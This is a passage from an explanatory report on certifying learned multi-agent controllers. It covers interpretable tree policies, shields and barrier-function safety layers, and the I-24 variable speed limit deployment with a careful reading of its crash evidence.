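The loss ranges from nothing to 44%. In the traffic-light task, which is scored by queue length, the trees did as well as the network or better. This may be because the method tries many sets of trees and keeps the best. The trees did 18% worse when three agents had to spread out over three targets. All of these tasks are simulations, and none includes people who react to the machines.

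A tree also needs inputs that people can understand, such as "distance to the nearest person". A robot with cameras would still need a network to work out that distance, and the tree can't reveal the network's mistakes. A tree doesn't remove the convention problem either. Trees distilled from a keep-left robot and a keep-right robot would both be easy to read, but the robots would still collide.

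### Does a certifier need an explanation?

People often want to know why the machines they work with act as they do. EASN's *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization*, a newsletter article about a European defence project, asks how a pilot or commander can trust a system that can't explain its decisions. It recommends trees that turn "hidden math" into "auditable rules". The pilots' association that rejects black-box systems takes a similar view.

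Readable policies also have practical benefits. Bastani and colleagues could repair their Pong tree because they could see where it went wrong. After an accident, an investigator could follow each of a drone's decisions through at most 15 questions. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) found that summaries of how agents cooperate helped people answer questions about them. That understanding matters to an operator who has to step in, but it doesn't show that the agents are safe.

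Others argue that a certifier needs only reliable limits on behaviour. Regulators license pilots on the basis of training, tests and records, without being able to read their brains. The rule that keeps an industrial robot at a safe distance from people works the same way however the robot chooses its movements. Explanations can also give false confidence if they describe a copy that differs from the machine.

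A tree can be easy for a computer to check but too large for a person to follow, so trees don't settle this dispute. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER's larger trees. The one for the simulated runner has nearly 10,000 nodes. Smaller trees are easier to read but may imitate the network poorly. The 199-node tree in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) chose the network's preferred action in only 78.3% of situations.

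How much an explanation of the agents' coordination helps depends on whether people can list the hazards in advance. If the only requirement is that the agents never collide, a sound limit on collisions is enough, and an explanation adds little. But a limit covers only the properties people specify. The Tartu cars that ignored the stop lines, for example, would have met a limit on collisions.

Experiments can reveal coordination habits without making the network readable. Grupen trained agents whose decisions have to pass through concepts that people understand, such as a teammate's position. Overwriting one concept and measuring the team's score shows whether the agents rely on it. In a cooking game, this test distinguished pairs that coordinated from pairs that worked independently, and it identified agents that left the work to their partners.

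A certifier could require a maker to test every rule it says its machines follow. The maker would change whatever the rule depends on, such as a stop line, a message or a partner's position, and report how often the machines' behaviour changes. Sisask and colleagues did this by hiding the stop lines from the Tartu cars, without having to read the model's weights. Such a test can show that the machines don't follow a claimed rule, but it isn't enough by itself to identify which rule they follow instead.

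## Can a separate safety layer carry the certificate?

Readable trees and proofs about networks both require engineers to examine the learned policy. Engineers can instead leave the policy uncertified and add a *safety layer*, a separate component that checks each of the policy's actions while the machine runs and blocks or changes unsafe ones. The certificate then covers the layer. For the corridor robot, the layer could be the few lines of code that cap its speed at blind corners. Developers can retrain the policy without redoing the safety argument, as long as the layer stays the same.

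A separate safety layer can carry the certificate only if it keeps the machine safe whatever the policy proposes. Enforcing a speed cap this way is easy, but preventing collisions is much harder because they also depend on what other people and machines do.

### Masks and shields

The simplest layer is an *action mask*, which sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose the corridor robot's policy gives "drive on" a probability of 0.6, "slow down" 0.3 and "stop" 0.1, and a rule forbids driving on past a closed door. After masking, the probabilities are 0.75 for slowing down and 0.25 for stopping.

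A mask needs a rule that identifies the forbidden actions from what the machine knows now. "Don't enter room 12" is such a rule. "Don't get into a position where a crash has become unavoidable" isn't, because somebody first has to work out which positions those are. A *shield* does this in advance, using a model of how the world moves:

1. Mark every joint state that contains a collision.
2. Mark every state in which all the available joint actions could lead to a marked state.
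3. Repeat step 2 until it finds no new states.
4. In the remaining states, allow only joint actions that can't lead to a marked state.

A shield keeps any policy safe during and after training, as *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes, provided that the model is right. But a single shield for the whole group soon becomes too large as robots are added. With 100 positions and five actions per robot, two robots have 250,000 combinations of state and action to check, and four have 62.5 billion.

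ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compared this design with *factored* shields in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021). Each factored shield covers part of the map and watches only the agents there, and agents switch shields when they cross a border. In four small gridworlds, factored shields prevented every collision, and the agents learned about as well as under one shared shield. In tests with four agents, the shared shield was infeasible, but the factored ones still worked. In one of those tests, agents without a shield earned more reward but collided more often.

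Later work, including *Compositional Shielding*, applies assume-guarantee reasoning to the agents' shields, but a walker has no shield. To include her in step 2, engineers would have to account for every move she could make. If she can move as fast as the robot, the marked states soon fill a narrow corridor.

### A backup that brakes

Real robots move through continuous space, so engineers can't list every state beforehand. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, check one state at a time while the robots move. They combine the learned policies with a hand-written backup that brakes as hard as possible. A state is *recoverable* if all the robots could brake to a halt from it without hitting anything. At every time step, the program does the following:

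1. It simulates one step in which all the robots follow their learned policies.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates braking until everyone has stopped.
3. If nobody crashes, it lets the learned actions through.
4. If somebody would crash, it makes those robots brake and checks again, because a braking robot may now be in another's way.

In one example with three robots, the middle one is heading for an obstacle, so the program makes it brake. The robot on the right would then run into it, so that robot has to brake too, while the robot on the left continues. A simpler shield that treats the group as one machine would have stopped all three.

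If the repeated checks find no safe mixture, all the robots brake. This always works, because the program allowed the previous step only after confirming that they could all brake from the resulting positions and speeds. So if the robots start at rest and apart, they stay safe forever.

The tests used 500 simulated runs per setting. With four robots and four obstacles, a robot using only the learned policies avoided collisions less than half the time, even though training had penalised collisions. With the backup, no robot collided in any run. The backup hardly reduced how often robots reached their goals when there were three of them, but reduced it substantially when there were four, probably because they got in each other's way more often and braked.

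The proof assumes that the program has the position of everything and an exact model of how each robot will move. The program also has to simulate any people in step 2. If the simulation shows a walker stopping too, but she keeps walking, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* measures how much safety margin is left, and the layer then limits how quickly the machine may use it up. The function $h$ is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. If a robot has to stay at least 1 metre from a walker and the distance between them is $d$, then $h = d - 1$. The layer enforces

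$$\dot h \ge -k h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $k$ is a rate that the engineers choose. The robot and the walker may therefore approach each other at no more than $kh$. If they always use the full allowance, the margin shrinks as $h_0 e^{-kt}$, where $h_0$ is the margin at the start, so it gets ever smaller but never reaches zero.

Suppose the two are 3 metres apart and $k$ is 1 per second. Then $h = 2$, and they may close at 2 metres per second. If the walker were a second robot with the same layer, they could split this equally and drive at 1 metre per second each. But she walks at 1.4, so the robot only gets what is left:

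| Distance | Margin $h$ | Closing speed allowed | Robot's top speed towards her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | 2 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 2.4 m | 1.4 m | 1.4 m/s | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | 1 m/s | −0.4 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | −1.2 m/s |

When the walker is 2 metres away, the robot has to back up at 0.4 metres per second. If there is a wall behind it, no action satisfies the condition, and the walker comes within 1 metre of the robot 0.7 seconds later.

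The layer changes the policy's action as little as possible. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, write this for a robot that acts in time steps:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \tfrac12 \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_t,$$

where $u$ is the action and $\gamma$ now stands for the share of the margin that the robot may use up in one step. With steps of 0.1 seconds and $\gamma = 0.1$, a margin of 2 metres may shrink to 1.8 in one step, which again allows 2 metres per second. If the policy proposes 0.5 metres per second, the layer leaves it alone, and if the policy proposes 0.9, the layer cuts it to 0.6.

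The formula treats the robot as if it could change speed instantly. When the two close at 2 metres per second, the permitted closing speed falls by 2 metres per second every second. The walker doesn't slow down, so the robot has to brake at 2 metres per second squared, and the corridor robot can only manage 1. Engineers therefore build the braking distance into $h$. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, add a margin of

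$$d_0 + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $d_0$ is a fixed distance, $v$ is the closing speed and $a$ is the braking capacity. For two robots they count both sets of brakes. At 2 metres per second, with brakes of 1 metre per second squared, the second term is 1 metre for two robots and 2 metres for a robot and a fixed obstacle. A robot that treated a walker as another robot would keep the smaller margin and rely on her to brake.

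Agents also need to know what the others are avoiding, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that most work on safety layers assumes they do. In their example, two robots carry furniture together and only one knows about an obstacle. When that robot's safety layer makes it swerve, the other compares the swerve with the planned movement to calculate where the obstacle is. The researchers tried this on four-legged robots. People have no such layer, so nobody can run the same calculation on their movements.

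### What the layer costs in performance

Safety layers prevent nearly all collisions in simulation, but the machines often stop doing their job well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured this for three simulated carriers moving a shared load through gates, corridors and a maze, with a barrier layer that checks the three carriers' actions together.

| Training | Success | Steps with a collision, per 1,000 | Load dropped |
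|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| Ordinary training, with the layer | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
| SAGE training, with the layer | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% |

The safety layer reduced collisions by 98.5%, but the carriers dropped the load more than twice as often. The layer limited the carriers' movements, and a sudden correction to one carrier pulls on the load and the other two carriers. Dropping a heavy table might be worse for a bystander than bumping into them, so a safety claim for this task would need a requirement about the load as well as one about collisions.

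Ordinary training doesn't teach a policy to avoid these corrections. If the policy proposes 0.9 or 1.2 metres per second, the layer reduces either to 0.6, so the reward doesn't favour the smaller proposal. During training, SAGE therefore adds a softer copy of the layer that corrects only part of the excess. If the copy removes four fifths of it, the two proposals become 0.66 and 0.72, and the policy can learn from the difference. The strict layer still determines what the carriers do. A second change makes each carrier's learning step fit better with what would help the whole team.

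SAGE's guarantee holds only if at least one action satisfies all the limits and the layer's forecast of the next step is accurate or errs on the cautious side. Some collisions remain, so these conditions don't always hold. When a person is one of the carriers, the layer takes her measured movement as given and adjusts only the robots. Li and colleagues carried boards and tables with two humanoid robots and a person. Clearance from obstacles never fell below 9 centimetres in the trials they measured, but four trials in each of two formations show little about rare failures.

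The carriers' policies are decision trees so that people can inspect them, but the layer can change what a tree proposes. Even after training with the softer copy, about 21% of the trees' proposals broke at least one limit, so an investigator would need both the tree and the layer's log to explain a robot's movement.

Guo and colleagues separate the two jobs more strictly. A learned planner gives each agent a short-term target, and a fixed controller steers towards it. For each constraint, the controller adds a variable that represents the remaining margin. It then directly calculates which movements keep that variable equal to the actual margin, so that the margin can't become negative. The states in which the two are equal form the *constraint manifold* of the title. This method avoids solving an optimisation problem at every step, which cut training from more than five days to 8–10 hours.

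To see what each part contributes, they also ran the controller without the learned planner, so that agents simply headed for their goals. Success means that an agent reaches its goal without a collision:

| Simulated task | Safe, layer alone | Success, layer alone | Success, with learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing out a set of goals | 97.6% | 49.2% | 87.3% |
| Reaching assigned goals | 98.8% | 71.0% | 71.9% |
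| Forming an evenly spaced line | 96.9% | 48.2% | 85.8% |
| Assigned goals, bicycle-like steering | 97.2% | 54.7% | 64.7% |
| Drones with simplified physics | 99.6% | 42.9% | 93.7% |
| Drones with realistic physics | 98.6% | 94.9% | 99.2% |

The safety layer alone kept more than 96% of agents safe in every task, but agents often got stuck or took poor routes. Adding learned planning raised success by more than 35 points in three tasks and by 1 to 10 points in the others. In two of those three tasks, the agents had to divide the goals among themselves, which a layer that only prevents collisions can't do. With the planner, 98.6% to 99.9% of agents stayed safe. Policies trained with three agents also stayed almost perfectly safe with up to 21 agents or obstacles.

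The proof doesn't guarantee 100% on a real computer, because it assumes that the controller acts continuously, observes every neighbour and never has to satisfy too many limits at once. An agent moving on a flat floor can satisfy only two limits at the boundary. A robot with a wall behind it and a person closing in on each side has three, so the proof doesn't cover it. Guo and colleagues also say their method is less suited to tasks with physical contact, which would include carrying a load with somebody.

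A safety layer can also push a policy into situations it never practised. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested robot arms that had learned three tasks by imitating people, while a ball moved across the table. The arms succeeded in 91% of runs without protection, but in only 4% with a barrier layer, which kept bending their path away from the ball. The researchers' own layer only slows the arm or stops it on its planned path, so the arm stays in familiar positions. With this layer, the arms succeeded in 69% of runs, or 72% if gentle contact was allowed. Most of the remaining drop from 91% seems to come from how their controller turns actions into movement, since success was only 70% with the safety check switched off.

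This suggests that a safety layer should try changing the timing of a machine's action before changing the action itself. The rule has limits in a corridor, where a robot that stops on its planned path may block someone's way.

### The speed-limit signs near Nashville

The best real example of this design is the 67 speed-limit signs on Interstate 24, which all run the same network, trained by Zhang and colleagues at Vanderbilt University in a simulator with eight signs. Each sign shows one limit for all lanes, and the signs stand about half a mile apart, so a driver approaching a jam should see the limit fall from one sign to the next.

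Every 30 seconds, the network receives five numbers for each sign: the speed and density of traffic at the sign's own sensor, the same two measurements from the next sensor back along the road, and the limit that the next sign ahead is about to show. It then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The program starts at the far end of the road and works backwards, so each sign can take the one ahead of it into account. In training, the reward penalised high limits in congested traffic, and favoured smooth slowdowns before a jam and high limits when the road was clear. Only 5% of the simulated drivers were set to comply with the signs.

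Four hand-written rules then limit what the signs can show:

| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Step mask | A sign may show at most 10 mph more than the next one ahead | If the next sign shows 30, only 30 and 40 remain |
| Speed matching | Keeps limits of 30 and 70 close to the actual speed of traffic | On a busy road moving at 42, 70 becomes 50 |
| Legal maximum | Caps the limit where the road has a lower maximum | 70 becomes 55 |
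| No bounce | No single sign may show more than both its neighbours | 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50 |

The traffic centre's software checks the limits again before it posts them. Before the launch in March 2024, the network ran for about two months on live data without controlling the signs. New software versions still go through about a month of this testing.

In its first six months the system made about 34 million decisions and affected 28 million trips. The team reports that up to 98% of decisions went through without a correction, but that figure covers only westbound signs over the whole day and leaves out signs on stretches with a lower legal maximum. With those signs included, the share was 81% westbound and 87% eastbound, because the network never learned about the lower maximum and kept proposing 70 mph. In the eastbound rush hour, the rules changed 13.5% of decisions even without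 those signs. On an empty road nearly every decision is 70 mph and needs no correction, so the all-day average makes the network look more reliable than it is when its choices matter.

The 98% also counts the step mask as part of the network, so it doesn't show how often the network would have broken the step rule without the mask.

The network did better than the hand-written program that previously controlled the signs. The team ran the older program alongside the network on the same data and checked both against cameras along a four-mile stretch on 15 weekday mornings. When a driver was about to meet traffic slower than 30 mph, the network had set the last sign to 30 in 88.6% of cases, compared with 74.4% for the older program. Both gave false warnings less than 2% of the time. The network reacted to unexpected congestion in under a minute on average, while the older program took just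 over two minutes.

### Did the signs reduce crashes?

The crash figures are much weaker evidence. The team compared the year before the signs started, in June 2023, with the year after:

| Crashes per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Signs showing a reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| Signs showing the normal limit | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier incident | 7.2 | 3.6 |

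The paper's headline figure, a 26% reduction in the crash rate, comes from adding the 14% fall in the first row to the 12% rise in the second. The total number of crashes barely changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5.5%. The signs did not exist in the "before" year, so the team had to calculate when they would have shown a reduced limit. The 14% fall was from about 221 crashes in one year to 190 in the next. If the true rate had stayed the same, a difference at least that large would appear about one time in eight.

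The learned network controlled the signs for only about three and a half months of the "after" year, and the older program controlled them for the rest. Variable speed limit signs have reduced crashes elsewhere without a learned controller. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a Belgian study that found 18% fewer injury crashes after signs went up.

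Later evaluations cover a longer period but have the same problem. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) summarises the state's final report, which runs to the end of 2024 and found 7% fewer primary crashes and 10% fewer rear-end collisions. Fatal crashes fell from nine a year to eight, which could easily be chance. *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), a University of Tennessee study for the state, found 14% fewer rear-end crashes, but secondary crashes fell by only 13.8%, not by half. Gu and Han note that crash records are spread across several databases and that nobody fully understands the differences between them.

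Gu and Han also found that rush-hour congestion started 20–30 minutes earlier after the signs went up and lasted 30–60 minutes longer. They suspect the signs' cautious settings are the reason. These totals don't separate the effect of the learned network from that of the program before it, so the evidence supports a modest safety benefit from the signs as a whole but gives little indication of what learning added.

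In its first year, the learned system made 70 million decisions and affected 55 million trips, according to CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, a notice on a research website. The corridor's traffic system is still running, and staff are managing it while they prepare a similar system for the parallel road, according to *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor*, the Tennessee Department of Transportation's official project page.

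### Why the signs were easier than a car

A sign has five possible actions, and anyone can understand them. The no-bounce rule concerns three neighbouring signs, which have only 125 combinations of limits, so an assessor could check them all by hand. A car steers and brakes on a continuous scale many times a second, and nobody can list all its choices or tell whether a choice is dangerous by looking at it alone.

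The rules for the signs also come from a highway manual and the traffic centre. They concern the signs themselves and measured traffic speeds, so the layer doesn't have to predict what any driver will do. "Don't cause a crash" does require prediction, because it depends on where everyone else will be in two seconds. Some rules for cars do fit a mask, such as staying out of a lane that the map marks as closed, but they don't cover most of driving.

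Finally, drivers can compensate for a wrong sign. If it shows 60 mph ahead of a jam, they can still see the brake lights and slow down. A car whose policy makes the same error keeps going. A pedestrian may have no time to respond, and the walker in the corridor may not have room to move aside.

The corridor robot falls in between. It is slow enough that most people can step aside, and the engineers could limit it to a few actions and cap its speed. But its safety layer still has to sense and predict people, and the robot moves a heavy object through a space where some of them are frail.

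Signs can also follow the four rules without being safe. A sign showing 60 in front of stationary traffic can satisfy all four, because speed matching applies only when the network picks 30 or 70. In the camera test, 11.4% of the warnings that drivers should have received were missing. A certificate based on the layer would show only that the signs follow the highway rules, so the quality of the warnings would need separate evidence.

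### What the layer depends on

A safety layer's guarantee depends on how accurately the robot senses its surroundings. Suppose the corridor robot measures the distance to the walker to within 0.3 metres and her speed to within 0.2 metres per second. If it measures her as 3 metres away and walking at 1.4 metres per second, she may really be 2.7 metres away and walking at 1.6. To allow for these errors, the layer must cut the robot's top speed from 0.6 metres per second to 0.1, and if it ignores them, its guarantee is false. No formula helps with someone behind a corner, whom the sensors can't detect.

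Testing such a system with its own sensors can overstate how well it works, as the results for the signs show. The system gave 98.0% of the warnings it should have when judged by the roadside radar that feeds the network, but 88.6% when judged by the cameras. The radar averages speeds over time and across lanes, which hides short slowdowns. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026), which collects lessons from the project, recommends checking sensors and data before building the model.

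If the layer and the policy use the same cameras and recognition software, one error can make both fail. If the software misses a pedestrian, the policy drives on and the layer doesn't intervene. A layer with its own sensor, such as a laser scanner that measures distances without recognising objects, avoids much of this problem. It still wouldn't stop a car from entering a closed freeway lane that has no obstacles in it.

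The safety layer relies on assumptions about people, just as a proof does. Römer and colleagues' guarantee, for example, holds only if people move no faster than an assumed speed, and setting that speed high brings back the freezing robot problem.

A safety layer can also cause deadlock. Suppose two robots with the barrier layer face each other in the corridor, 3 metres apart, and their policies always propose driving forward. Each gets half the allowance, so both slow down as they approach, and after five seconds they are just over a centimetre outside the minimum distance. They will never collide, but they will also never get past each other. Engineers can add a rule for which robot backs up, but a person doesn't know this convention between robots.

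Most safety layers fall back on stopping, which isn't always safe. A car that brakes to a halt on a freeway may be hit from behind, and robotaxis waiting at dark traffic lights in San Francisco held up ambulances and fire engines. A two-legged robot that freezes mid-step can fall over, and a robot that stops while carrying one end of a table leaves its partner holding the other. A drone can hover only until its battery runs out. Engineers therefore have to decide, for each place and task, what the machine should do when no safe action is left, and the certificate has to include evidence that this last resort is acceptable there.
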